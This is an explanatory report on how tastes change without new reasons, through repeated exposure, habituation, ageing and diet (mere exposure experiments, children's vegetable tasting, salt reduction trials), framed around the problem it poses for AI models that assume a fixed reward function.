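# How preferences change through habit, ageing and diet, and what this means for models with a fixed reward function

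## What counts as a change of preference without reasons or new information?

A preference is one person's ranking of options at one time. People's rankings change over the years, sometimes because of something they have learned or thought through, and sometimes without either. Suppose someone who has always put two spoons of sugar in her coffee stops because the office kitchen has run out, and never starts again. A year later a colleague hands her a sweet coffee and she finds it unpleasant, though she has read nothing new about sugar and has not argued herself into disliking it. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have all tried to describe changes like hers, as have, more recently, people who build AI systems that learn what a user wants. Their usual models score everything that happens to a person by one fixed rule, but the coffee drinker's rule seems to have changed.

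### Preference, utility and reward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006, revised 2022) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". The woman has a preference in this sense if she ranks sweet coffee above black on a given Monday, but just liking sweet coffee is not enough. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the word more widely, for any conscious or unconscious mental process that brings about liking or disliking. The narrower sense is easier to work with, because an observer can check a ranking against choices or ratings.

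A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for more preferred options. For example, it might assign 2 to sweet coffee and 1 to black coffee. If only the order matters, 50 and 3 describe the same preference.

When choices come in a sequence, modellers use a reward function, a rule that scores each step, and the agent seeks the largest total. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) gives the usual form, $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which is the score for moving from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ by taking action $a_t$. The coffee drinker's reward function might give 2 for each step that ends with a sweet coffee in her hand and 1 for each that ends with a black one. Because the agent adds the scores, their sizes now matter as well as their order, and two black coffees are worth exactly as much as one sweet one.

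The reward function is one part of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice in machine learning. The other parts are a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A small MDP of a coffee drinker's morning could have the states "no coffee", "black coffee" and "sweet coffee", the actions "make it black" and "make it sweet", and a one-in-ten chance that the machine is broken and she gets no coffee. The reward for a step depends only on the action and the states before and after it, so the coffees she drank last month don't affect the reward unless the modeller includes them in the state.

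### Five explanations for one refusal

The colleague sees only that she turns down a drink she would have accepted a year ago. At least five things could explain that.

A woman who switches from sweet coffee to black may have learned something. To take invented numbers, suppose she scores a life of sweet coffee with sound teeth at 10, sweet coffee with tooth decay at 0 and black coffee at 8. She thinks sweet coffee carries a 10 per cent risk of decay, so it is worth 9 to her on average, and she drinks it. Her dentist then persuades her that the risk is 30 per cent. Sweet coffee is now worth 7 on average, and she switches to black, though her three scores are the same as before. Philosophers call this doxastic change, meaning a change of preference caused by a change of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Jeffrey's model of it, in which a person's evaluation of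 each complete possible world stays fixed and only the probabilities change.

Deliberation can change a preference without new facts. She may have known for years what sugar does to teeth and what her dentist charges before she connected the two one evening. Discovering what one liked all along is similar. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a model in which all preference change is discovery, because people have a true ranking that they don't know at first and gradually learn. Her change may be a discovery if she had never tasted decent black coffee before the sugar ran out. The paper contrasts discovery with genuine change, which happens through drift, an act of will or a transformation in a person's life, and leaves the new preferences no better informed than the old.

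The state of the body can also change preferences. *Predicting Hunger*, by Read and van Leeuwen, describes an experiment in which office workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. According to *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, by Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), 78 per cent of those who chose while hungry, for a time when they would again be hungry, picked crisps, nuts or chocolate over fruit, compared with 26 per cent of those who chose just after lunch, for a time just after lunch. Hunger is one of what George Loewenstein, in an earlier essay, calls visceral factors, along with cravings, thirst, moods and pain. An experimenter can also cause such a shift deliberately. Brian Gibbs mentions giving people coffee to make them energetic, or prompting them to think of happy events, while keeping the options and their presentation constant.

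Sources differ on whether any of these shifts counts as a change of preference. Read and van Leeuwen describe preferences that fluctuate with hunger. But the office worker's shift is temporary, since lunch restores the old ranking, while eating does not reverse the coffee drinker's shift.

Changed perception is the hardest of the rival explanations to tell apart from changed liking, because either can lower her preferred level, the amount of sugar she adds when free to choose. Let $c$ be the amount of sugar in a cup, $p(c)$ how sweet the cup tastes to her, and $h$ the pleasure she takes in each degree of tasted sweetness, so her pleasure in the cup is $h(p(c))$. Suppose $h$ is highest at a tasted sweetness of 5 on a ten-point scale, and a year ago it took two spoons to reach 5. If one spoon is now enough, and two spoons taste like an 8, she will add less sugar and dislike the colleague's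 cup although $h$ has not changed. Alternatively, two spoons may still taste like a 5, but she has come to like a 2 best.

In taste research, it is easy to mistake a difference in $p$ between two people for a difference in $h$. In *Is Sweet Taste Perception Associated with Sweet Food Liking and Intake?*, a study of healthy young women, those who tasted glucose solutions as sweeter liked sweet drinks less and ate sweet foods less often. Perception and pleasure can also vary separately, at least in rats. In *Behavioral Disassociation of Perceived Sweet Taste Intensity and Hedonically Positive Palatability*, Fonseca, Sandoval-Herrera and colleagues (2020) trained rats to report how strong a sugar solution seemed, and separated those reports from how palatable the rats found it.

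The remaining case is a changed liking for the same perceived taste. The person ranks the same cup differently, with the same beliefs about it, the same appetite and the same sensation. Anyone who accepts that tastes change at all will count this as a change of preference without reasons or new information. In the other four cases, a sceptic can always point to something else that changed and maintain that the underlying preference stayed the same.

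New information can trigger a change of preference without being a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Richard Brandt's example of a rich man who dislikes luxury goods because he grew up poor. If he avoids them because he thinks they will ruin him, correcting that belief will end the aversion. If the aversion has become a trait, he may agree that he can afford anything in the shop and still not want it. In von Wright's terms, explained in the encyclopedia's *Preference Logic* entry, his preference has changed from extrinsic (based on reasons) to intrinsic. A belief may well have played a part in forming a taste, so the useful test is whether the taste would disappear if the person gave up the belief.

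### Repetition, maturation and diet

Loewenstein and colleagues list habit formation, mood swings, social influence, maturation and changes in the environment among the things that alter tastes. Of the ways preferences change without reasons, repetition, maturation and change of diet have the most evidence. Repeated exposure to something can raise or lower a person's liking for it. Maturation changes preferences through bodily growth and ageing, whatever the person has chosen, as when a child loses the taste for very sweet things. A change of diet shifts the general level of salt, sugar or fat in what someone eats, and perhaps also the level that tastes right, though the review *Taste Plasticity in Nutrition and Health* finds the effects of diet on taste better established for salt than for sugar. These routes overlap. The coffee drinker who gave up sugar, for example, changed her diet but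 also had repeated exposure to black coffee, over a few hundred cups.

Repetition and diet depend on what a person does or what other people serve her. Maturation mostly does not, since a child grows whether her parents buy sweet cereal or plain. Loewenstein and colleagues write enjoyment as $u(c, s)$, where $c$ is what the person consumes and $s$ is a "state" that represents her tastes and can reflect either past behaviour or outside factors. If the state depends on behaviour, next year's state follows from this year's state and consumption, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, c_t)$, so each cup she drinks gives her some pleasure now and slightly changes how she will rank later cups. If the state depends only on age, then $s_t = g(t)$, and nothing she drinks affects her tastes.

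A person who understands how repetition and diet affect her tastes can change them deliberately, and so can whoever controls what she eats. Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which preferences shape behaviour and behaviour, which often comes first, gives rise to new preferences. As *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out, an AI system's actions can also influence the preferences it is supposed to serve. Designers do not face this difficulty in quite the same form when they combine the wishes of several people.

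### How researchers measure a change

Researchers measure preferences by asking people to rate how pleasant something is, weighing the salt and sweetener they add to their own food, offering them choices, or looking at what they buy.

Ratings are the closest measure of liking itself, and the same person can rate the strength of a taste separately. The review *Impact of Nutritional Intervention on Taste Perception* summarises a careful example. Every month for five months, participants tasted vanilla puddings with anything from no added sugar to 52 per cent by weight, and raspberry drinks with up to 25 per cent, and rated the sweetness and pleasantness of each on separate scales. Everyone kept to their normal diets for the first month. One group then cut its intake of simple sugars by 40 per cent for three months while a control group carried on as before, and in the last month everyone ate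 as they liked. Participants also rated salted broth and crackers, which helps show whether any shift is specific to sweetness.

What people do is only a rough guide to what they like. *Reducing sugar use in coffee while maintaining enjoyment* (2020), a randomised trial similar to the opening case, compared three ways of giving up sugar: reducing it gradually, using an approach based on mindfulness, and repeatedly drinking sugar-free coffee. All three groups drank more sugar-free coffee, and the increase lasted six months. Yet the group that cut down gradually came to like sugar-free coffee less, so a count of cups alone would have wrongly suggested that they had acquired a taste for it. Behaviour also changed more than liking in a tea trial reported in the University of Leeds' *Going tea-total*. Of the men who cut down gradually, 42 per cent gave up sugar, compared with 6 per cent of the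 controls, but their enjoyment of tea stayed about the same.

Economists who infer preferences from purchases rely on a consistency rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, if someone chooses X when Y is available, she must never choose Y and not X on a budget that allows both. The coffee drinker breaks this rule. Last January she bought the sweetened latte when the plain one was also on sale, and this January she did the reverse. The economist must either call her inconsistent or treat her preferences as holding only at a particular time. A longer record of her choices does not settle which of the five explanations is right. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studied moral choices that people made repeatedly over time, found it hard to identify the mechanism of change for any one individual, because the data did not include the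 person's reasons for changing.

Researchers who want to exclude new information therefore have to design their study to do so. The options should be familiar, since people learn something from a first taste. There should be a control group, because the changing seasons, ageing and repeated testing may also alter the ratings. Participants should not know what the experimenters hope to find, because they might give the expected answer or start thinking about their health. This last condition often can't be met. ISRCTN's *Intervention to test the feasibility and effectiveness of sweetness preference reduction*, a trial registration, describes a study of whether students who taper or stop the sugar in their tea come to like it unsweetened. These students can't avoid knowing that they are cutting down on sugar.

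A manufacturer can alter the drink instead. In *Change in liking following reduction in sweetness level of carbonated beverages* (2024), a pair of double-blind trials that PepsiCo presents on its research site, habitual soft-drink consumers in the United States and Mexico drank either the usual product or a less sweet one for six months. PepsiCo's commercial interest is a reason for caution about the results. According to *Taste Plasticity in Nutrition and Health*, among Americans used to full-sugar drinks, liking for less sweet ones held steady in the groups that switched and fell in the control group, which did not. Without the control group, a before-and-after comparison would have found no effect of switching. Perceived sweetness did not change in these groups, which points to a difference in liking. Among Americans used to low-calorie drinks, though, an abrupt switch made strong sugar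 solutions taste sweeter, and the Mexican participants showed no significant change in liking or perceived sweetness.

### The assumption of one fixed function

Standard consumer theory and standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, score every period with the same function. The consumer of the textbooks maximises

$$u(c_1) + \delta u(c_2) + \delta^2 u(c_3) + \dots$$

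where $\delta$ is a discount factor a little below one. The learning agent maximises the same kind of sum with $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ in place of $u(c_t)$. Discounting gives later periods less weight, but it leaves the ranking within each period alone: multiply 2 and 1 by 0.95 and sweet coffee is still ahead. To describe a change of taste directly, the function would need a date of its own, $u_1$, $u_2$, $u_3$ and so on.

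Most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do, according to Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues in *Preference Change*. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* finds that existing techniques in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, represent human preferences by a "single, static reward function".

Modellers have good reasons to keep the reward function fixed. If it may change at any moment, it fits every possible behaviour and predicts none. Her switch to black coffee can be explained by a change in preference, but so could a switch back tomorrow. A fixed function also gives a single answer to whether a year of sweet coffee went better for her than a year of black, whereas with two rankings the answer depends on which one is used. Engineers have a more practical reason, since they cannot tell whether this week's version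 of an agent does better than last week's if the scoring has changed in between. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in 1977 and argued that stable preferences could explain even habit, addiction and fashion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their argument probably does not cover every case, but it led economists to largely stop discussing preference change.

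A fixed reward function can still produce changing choices. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* gives the example of a reward that depends on the whole history and equals 1 only if dessert comes after the main course. An agent with this reward function will turn down dessert at the start of the meal and take it at the end. The coffee drinker, however, preferred sweet coffee to black one January and black to sweet the next, so no fixed function of the cup alone can describe her. A modeller has to either let the function change or keep it fixed and include her year of black coffee in what it scores.

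## When does repetition make people like a thing more, and when less?

To include a year of black coffee in a model, the modeller has to know whether that year made the woman like the coffee more or less, and by how much. People can grow fond of songs, faces and vegetables they encounter often, but they can also tire of them. Which of these happens depends largely on how many times they have encountered the thing and how close together the encounters were.

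### Zajonc's experiments

The psychologist Robert Zajonc named the rise in liking with repetition the mere exposure effect in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). He had noticed that people tend to like what is common. When high-school students in the American Midwest rated ten vegetables, their ratings roughly followed how often each name appeared in print, with corn at the top and parsnips at the bottom. But liking could also make things common, since growers may plant a lot of roses because people like them. To test whether exposure causes liking, he needed an experiment in which he set the frequencies himself.

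In the first experiment, 72 people individually took part in what they thought was a study of pronouncing foreign words. The experimenter held up a card with an invented "Turkish" word for about two seconds, said it aloud and had the participant repeat it. Of the twelve words, two appeared 25 times, two appeared ten times, and the rest appeared five times, twice, once or never. Participants were then told that the words were adjectives, and guessed how good each one's meaning was on a scale from 0 to 6. Zajonc varied which words each person saw often, so the result could not be due to some words sounding nicer than others. All twelve words got higher ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. If exposure made no difference, the chance of that would be $(1/2)^{12}$, or about 1 in 4,000.

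In the second experiment, participants only looked at Chinese-like characters, to rule out that people had just given higher ratings to words they found easy to say. In the third, students looked at yearbook photographs of men from another university and rated how much they might like each man.

| What participants saw | Mean rating, never shown | Mean rating, shown 25 times |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 2.56 | 3.61 |
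| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 |

The photographs matter most here, because guessing that a word means something good is different from liking it. They also gave the least consistent results, with only nine of the twelve faces showing the effect. Zajonc describes an earlier study by Becknell, Wilson and Baird that came closer to real choices. Women who had watched slides of nonsense syllables chose between boxes of nylon stockings, and tended to take the box labelled with the syllable they had seen more often.

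In the experiments with words and characters, the ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, $n$:

$$L(n) = a + b \log n$$

On this curve, going from one showing to two increases liking as much as going from ten to twenty. Zajonc used the curve to explain why two other researchers had found that repetition did not affect liking for ordinary English words. Someone who has read a word a thousand times adds only 1 per cent to her experience of it by reading it ten more times.

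### Where the curve turns

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. This is a moderate effect, with exposure accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in ratings. Liking usually peaked within ten to twenty showings and in some experiments then fell, whereas a logarithmic curve would keep rising.

Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, returned to the question with 268 curves from 81 articles. They found an upward slope together with a negative quadratic term, which makes an inverted U. In its simplest form that is

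$$L(n) = a + bn - cn^2$$

with $b$ and $c$ both positive. Liking peaks at $n = b/2c$, and each showing after that lowers it. A quadratic of this kind always has a peak somewhere, even if it lies beyond the largest number of showings that anyone tried, so the formula alone doesn't prove that people got bored. Nor is there one turning point for everything. Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for visual material but not for sounds, and for showings shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute.

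Attention seems to matter too. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner had people either concentrate on music or hear it incidentally. Incidental listeners most liked the music they had heard most often. Focused listeners at first liked the most realistic pieces more with each hearing, then less. For more artificial sequences of tones, this later fall was weak or absent. So people's liking for a song may keep growing for longer when it plays in the background of a shop than when they concentrate on it through headphones.

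Repetition sometimes has no effect on liking. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a 2022 experiment by Chow and colleagues in which younger and older adults viewed faces a varying number of times and later rated how much they would like each person. The team used methods that had produced the effect before, but found substantial evidence against any effect of repetition. One failure does not outweigh several hundred studies, but it is a reason not to treat 0.26 as a constant, particularly for faces.

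### Repeated tasting in children

Bornstein found the effect weaker in children than in adults, although most of the evidence on food comes from children. Leann Birch and Diane Marlin began this work in 1982 with fourteen two-year-olds. Over about 25 days they let each child taste five unfamiliar cheeses or fruits, one 20 times and the others 15, 10, 5, and either 2 or 0 times. They then offered the foods in pairs. The more often the children had tasted a food, the more often they chose it, with a correlation of 0.94 across the two experiments. That figure is based on averages for a handful of foods, so it shows a regular pattern in the group but is a poor guide to any one child.

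Individual children turned out to differ a great deal. Caton, Blundell and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Eat Vegetables in Early Life*, combined data on 332 children in Britain, France and Denmark, aged between four months and just over three years. Each child had between five and ten tastings of artichoke purée, and the researchers weighed what was left. They sorted the children by how their intake moved:

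| Group | Share of children | What they did | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 40% | Ate about 17 g more at each tasting | 20 months |
| Plate-clearers | 21% | Ate most of it from the start | 12 months |
| Non-eaters | 16% | Ate less than 10 g by the fifth tasting | 28 months |
| Others | 23% | No steady pattern | 17 months |

A rise in average intake therefore comes mostly from the learners, who were two in five of the children. The plate-clearers had little room to eat more, and the non-eaters continued to eat only about 4 g at a time. Parents also rated the non-eaters as the fussiest group. The difference in age fits the growth of food neophobia, a reluctance to try new foods that develops after infancy. Adding sugar to the purée did not change the share of learners, but adding oil reduced it to 28 per cent.

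The usual advice is that children aged two to five need eight to ten tastings to come to like a food, according to *Effectiveness of a kindergarten-based intervention to increase vegetable intake and reduce food neophobia*, a Norwegian trial, although several studies have found that three to five are enough. Caton and colleagues note that many mothers give up after five attempts, and *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children Through Taste Exposure, Sensory Learning and Nutrition Education* suggests that parents mistake the child's grimace for a lasting dislike.

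In *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, a trial in Danish kindergartens, Karagiannaki, Ritz and colleagues (2021) gave children aged three to six seven servings of daikon, a large white radish, either twice a week, weekly or fortnightly. All three groups ate more until about the fourth serving and then levelled off. The control group, which tasted daikon only on test days, also came to like it more and eat more of it. The researchers conclude that even a few small tastings are enough. That may be right, but the controls were also growing older, getting used to the researchers and eating alongside their friends, and the trial can't separate these causes without a group that never tasted daikon. Control groups also ate more in three of the 13 studies of repeated exposure covered by the review *Improving Children's Diets by Introducing Fruits and Vegetables in Group-Based Settings*.

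Some of the gains last. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* describes a Danish trial with 104 toddlers in which those who had tasted plain artichoke purée ten times were still eating more of it six months later. But the results are sometimes weaker when researchers also ask about liking. Preschools in Head Start, the American programme for low-income families, served certain fruits and vegetables twice a week for eight months. According to *To Taste or Not to Taste*, the children became more willing than those at a comparison centre to try three of the nine foods (turnip, swede and beetroot), but they did not like any of the vegetables more than the other children did.

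### Learning to like chilli

Chilli hurts to eat, and small children and most other mammals reject it, yet a large part of the world's population eats it daily. In a study published in 1980, Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller examined how this happens in a Mexican village and among American students. Children in the village ate chilli in small, gradually increasing amounts between the ages of about three and six, and were soon adding it to their own food.

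Regular chilli eaters come to enjoy the same burn that once put them off. Rozin and Schiller found that they were somewhat less sensitive to it, but the difference was too small to explain the change. In the notation used earlier for sweetness, $p$, the strength of the sensation, had hardly changed, but $h$, the pleasure taken in it, had gone from negative to positive.

Repetition alone may not be enough to create a liking for chilli. Rozin and colleagues fed rats chilli-flavoured food for months and mostly failed to give them a taste for it. Village children eat chilli at family meals, in food they already like, and watch older siblings enjoy it. Rozin and Schiller suggested that people enjoy the burn partly because they know it is harmless, much as they enjoy a roller coaster.

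### Tiring of a food

In a fourth experiment, Zajonc projected the invented words on a screen and recorded changes in the electrical conductance of participants' skin, which rises when a person is aroused. The response to a word shrank each time it reappeared, and settled at a low level after seven or eight showings. A word that first appeared on the 67th trial still produced a strong response, so drowsiness alone does not explain the decline. This weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus is called habituation. People will like a new thing better as any unease about it fades, but they may like it less if it delighted them at first and the delight fades.

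With food, the second kind of fading can happen within one meal. Barbara Rolls and colleagues (1981) asked people to taste and rate eight foods, eat one of them for lunch, and rate all eight again two minutes and twenty minutes after the meal. Pleasantness ratings fell more for the food they had eaten than for the other seven, an effect the researchers called sensory-specific satiety. Fullness alone would not explain it, because a full stomach should make all foods less appealing to about the same degree. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people an unexpected second course, and people ate more of it if their liking for that food had not fallen much.

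Sensory-specific satiety reverses preferences, but only for a while. Someone who ranks sausages above cheese at noon may rank cheese above sausages at one o'clock and be back to sausages by the evening. One way to write this is

$$v_i(t) = b_i - s_i(t)$$

where $v_i(t)$ is how pleasant food $i$ is at time $t$, $b_i$ is her usual liking for it, and $s_i(t)$ is a penalty that jumps when she eats it and dies away over the next few hours. Like the office workers' hunger, this is a passing state of the body. Lasting boredom would be a fall in $b_i$ itself, or a penalty that no longer has time to clear before the next meal.

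Monotonous diets have an effect that outlasts the meal. In 1985 Rolls and de Waal reported on Ethiopian refugees, some of whom had lived on the same three foods for about six months. These refugees found the taste of those foods less pleasant than the taste of three foods they had not been eating. Refugees who had arrived two days earlier showed no such difference. The study compared groups of people in desperate circumstances, so it can't settle the cause, but experiments point the same way. Leonard Epstein and colleagues (2011) served women macaroni cheese either on five consecutive days or once a week for five weeks. The women who had it daily ate less as the days went by, but those who had it weekly did not. Even the daily servings were a day apart, which is much longer than sensory-specific satiety normally lasts.

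Some foods lose their appeal with repetition more than others. Marion Hetherington and colleagues had people eat either chocolate or bread and butter every day for about three weeks, and found that chocolate lost some of its appeal while bread and butter did not. Intense flavours may wear out faster, or people who already eat bread every day may be as tired of it as they will ever get. These results also don't show how long the boredom lasts once people return to a varied diet. The report turns next to trials that change a person's whole diet for months, which test a different kind of repetition because the person meets a new level of salt or sugar across many foods.

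People get used to circumstances as well as to foods, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Surveys that follow the same people for years only partly support the influential early idea that everyone drifts back to a personal baseline of happiness. In a large German panel, Richard Lucas and colleagues (2003) found that life satisfaction rose around the time of a wedding and on average returned to near its old level within a few years, though people varied widely. Lucas reported in 2007 that satisfaction dropped after the onset of a serious disability and recovered little. Hedonic adaptation need not change a preference, since a woman can stop being thrilled by her new flat and still refuse to swap it for the old one.

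### Does exposure only teach that a thing is safe?

A sceptic can accept all the evidence that liking rises with repetition and still deny that tastes have changed. Perhaps a child who has eaten artichoke paste ten times has only learned that it doesn't make her ill. Suppose she scores harmless artichoke paste at 6, a cracker at 3 and being poisoned at −20. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the paste is poisonous, its expected score is 0.8, so she takes the cracker. After ten tastings without illness, she puts the risk at 2 per cent. The paste's expected score is now about 5.5, so she prefers it to the cracker, though her scores for the three outcomes haven't changed, as in the dentist example.

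Zajonc's own theory in 1968 was similar. He proposed that a new stimulus arouses fear, which fades with each meeting that brings no harm. But his results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the objection. Ratings started slightly below the scale's midpoint of 3 for things people had never seen, and rose well above it with repetition. Removing a worry should only bring a neutral character or word up to neutral, so something else has to explain why people came to think well of it.

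His fuller reply was that liking can grow even when the person has no belief to revise. In 1980 he and William Kunst-Wilson flashed irregular octagons at people for a thousandth of a second each, too briefly to see properly. When participants later saw each octagon next to a new one, they picked out the old shape 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, but they preferred it 60 per cent of the time. People who didn't know they had seen a shape before could hardly have reasoned that it did them no harm last time. Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992), in *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, compared stimuli shown for five thousandths of a second with stimuli shown for half a second, and found that liking rose more for the briefer ones.

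In his 2001 article *Mere Exposure*, Zajonc suggested that the effect could count as a form of classical conditioning in which the stimulus becomes linked with the absence of anything unpleasant. This partly supports the sceptic, because a nervous system that responds this way is in some sense tracking safety. But the earlier test was whether a person would lose the taste if she gave up the belief, and here she has no belief to give up.

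The evidence from unseen stimuli is weaker than it once seemed. *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) cites several later studies suggesting that the effect is smaller or absent when people are unaware of the exposure. People who fail a recognition test may also have noticed the stimulus at the time.

Mrkva and Van Boven's own results also count against the safety account. If people came to like a character because they learned it was harmless, seeing it nine times should have the same effect whatever else was in the slideshow. In earlier experiments, however, characters that appeared nine times scored 0.77, on a scale from −3 to 3, when the others in the slideshow appeared three times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. These figures come from separate experiments, so Mrkva and Van Boven ran one that varied relative and absolute frequency independently. Relative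 frequency affected liking, but the absolute number of showings had no significant effect. They conclude that people like frequent images partly because those images stand out. If so, some of what researchers have called mere exposure depends on what else people see, and may disappear when that changes.

The sceptic has a stronger case with food, because people notice what they eat and swallowing something unfamiliar carries a real risk, so a child has good reason to watch what happens. Birch, McPhee and colleagues (1987), in *What kind of exposure reduces children's food neophobia?*, let children either taste new foods repeatedly or only look at and smell them. Looking made children like the look of the foods more, but only tasting made them prefer the taste. This fits the idea that children needed to find out what the food did to them, but it also fits the idea that people get used to a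 flavour by tasting it. The Head Start result fits the safety account even more closely, since the children became more willing to try the vegetables without liking them more.

A cleaner test would use foods that children already know to be harmless and still dislike. *Eating Veggies Is Fun!*, a pilot study with 50 participants in Los Angeles, came close. Average liking for five disliked vegetables rose from 3.1 to 3.6 out of 5 over four weeks, while liking for seven vegetables that participants already enjoyed did not rise. But the study had no control group, and low ratings tend to rise on a second measurement anyway. The review of group settings describes another study in which children did not eat more raw broccoli after repeated exposure to it alone, but did when it came with a sauce they liked. For vegetables that are new to a child, some of the gain probably comes from learning that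 they are safe, and the trials so far don't show how much. Chilli is harder to explain this way, because knowing that the burn is harmless gives a person a reason to stop fearing it but does not make it pleasant.

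## Does a changed diet change what people like to eat?

Someone who cuts down on salt eats slightly blander versions of dozens of familiar foods, several times a day for months. She already knows that bread and soup are safe, so if she comes to like them with less salt, learning that they are harmless probably doesn't fully explain the change. Researchers have run trials of this kind with salt, sugar and fat. The salt trials give the clearest evidence that tastes change, while most of the sugar trials found no change in liking.

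### Less salt

The Arctic explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson lived for a time with Inuit groups who did not add salt to their food. He found the food bland at first and craved salt, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Strategies to Reduce Sodium Intake in the United States* (2010). Within a few months he had stopped wanting salt, and he disliked salted food when he tasted it.

Bertino, Beauchamp and Engelman tested this more carefully in *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982). Young adults rated salt in water, soup and crackers for two months on their usual diets, then for five months on low-sodium diets that they managed themselves. A control group ate as much salt as it liked throughout. The dieters came to prefer less salt in both soup and crackers, while the control group did not. The Institute of Medicine calls the number of participants very small,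 but adds that Elmer found much the same in 1988 with many more people.

*Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (Blais and colleagues, 1986) reports a randomised trial, with US public funding, that followed adults with normal blood pressure for a year. At intervals, participants salted a cream soup until it tasted right. People on the low-sodium diet brought it to 0.72 per cent salt at the start and 0.33 per cent by week 24. They also rated very salty soup lower than before and mildly salted soup higher. The amounts they added were similar at weeks 13, 24 and 52, so most of the change came in the first three months and then held.

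As with sugar in coffee, a fall in the preferred level could still be a change in perception. Suppose the strength of the taste rises in proportion to the concentration of salt, $c$, so that $p(c) = kc$. If a person likes a taste of strength $s^*$ best, her preferred level is

$$c^* = \frac{s^*}{k}$$

The preferred salt level falls if $k$ rises, meaning that the same food tastes saltier, or if $s^*$ falls, meaning that she now likes a weaker taste best. The 1982 cracker results partly support the first explanation, since Bertino and colleagues found that the salt in the crackers tasted stronger after the diet. But they reported a stronger taste only for the crackers, and the preferred level fell in the soup as well.

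The change in the year-long trial also seems too large to be explained by perception alone. If $s^*$ stayed fixed, $k$ would have to rise by a factor of $0.72/0.33 \approx 2.2$ to lower the preferred level from 0.72 to 0.33 per cent, which means the same soup would have to taste more than twice as salty. This is a rough estimate, because taste strength is not exactly proportional to concentration, but the largest change in perceived strength in the sugar trials described below was about 40 per cent. At least some of the change with salt is therefore probably a change in liking.

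Outside trials, liking and intake are less closely connected. *Salt taste perceptions and preferences are unrelated to sodium* found no relation between how much salt 24 young and 24 older adults liked in chicken broth and the sodium in their diet records. Results from other surveys differ, as *The Influence of Taste Liking on the Consumption of Nutrient Rich* notes, partly because sodium intake is hard to measure and depends on more than taste. Someone may eat a lot of salty bread because it is cheap. The survey and trial results can both be right, because the surveys compare different people, while the trials compare the same people before and after a change.

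### Is it the taste of salt or the sodium?

A low-salt diet makes food taste less salty and reduces the body's sodium intake, and either change might alter how salty people like their food. Severe sodium loss, for instance, can make people and animals seek out salt.

In an experiment published in 1986, Bertino, Beauchamp and Engelman tried to find out whether the level of salt people prefer depends on tasting salt or on sodium in the body. According to the record of their US National Institutes of Health grant in Grantome, a database of research grants, volunteers on a controlled high-salt diet would take the extra salt either in their food, where they could taste it, or in capsules. If sodium in the body sets the preferred level, both groups should come to like saltier food, but if tasting salt sets it, only the first group should. The Institute of Medicine reports that preferences shifted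 upwards on the higher-salt diet. It does not give the capsule group's ratings separately, but concludes from several lines of evidence that such shifts come from tasting salt and not from the body's regulation of sodium.

*Failure to compensate decreased dietary sodium with increased table salt usage* (Beauchamp, Bertino and Engelman, 1987) may point the same way, although its participants' ratings of salty tastes did not change. Eleven students ate all their meals at a clinical research centre. For ten weeks the researchers roughly halved the sodium in the food, from about 3,100 to 1,600 mg a day, and gave each student a saltshaker, which they weighed without the students' knowledge. The students put back less than 20 per cent of the missing sodium, so their total intake fell by about 40 per cent, as the Los Angeles Times' *Salt Shaker Exonerated in Dietary ‘Myth’* reported.

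This seems to contradict the 1982 trial, which cut sodium by 30 to 50 per cent, according to the Institute of Medicine. Eleven students may have been too few to show a shift. But the Institute also points out that salt from a shaker sits on the surface of food, so a small amount tastes strong. The students may therefore have tasted nearly as much salt as before while eating far less sodium. If preference depends on taste rather than sodium intake, their preferred level should have stayed the same.

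### Reducing salt gradually

If people adapt to what they taste, manufacturers could lower salt in steps too small to notice. According to the Institute of Medicine, people generally can't detect a difference of less than about 10 per cent in simple solutions, though the threshold varies between foods. In *Sodium Reduction in Bouillon*, Bobowski and Vickers worked out that a broth would need twelve such steps to go from 16.0 to 4.1 grams of salt per litre, with each step removing about 11 per cent of the remaining salt.

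People accept gradual changes well. *Effect of Salt Reduction on Consumer Acceptance and Sensory Quality of Food* describes a trial in which people ate a buffet breakfast on weekdays for four weeks. Some of them got bread whose salt content gradually fell by half, and they did not eat less of it. This alone doesn't show that they had come to prefer less salty bread, because they may not have noticed the difference or may have put something salty on top. To find out whether their preference had changed, the researchers would have to offer the original bread again and see whether it now tasted too salty.

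Adaptation also takes time. *Exploratory Studies on the Potential Health Benefits of Spices and Herbs* reports that liking for a low-salt tomato soup did not change when people ate it for three consecutive days. *Strategies for Reducing Salt and Sugar Intakes in Individuals* reports that a lasting shift in preference occurs four to twelve weeks after the start of a low-sodium diet, which fits the year-long soup trial.

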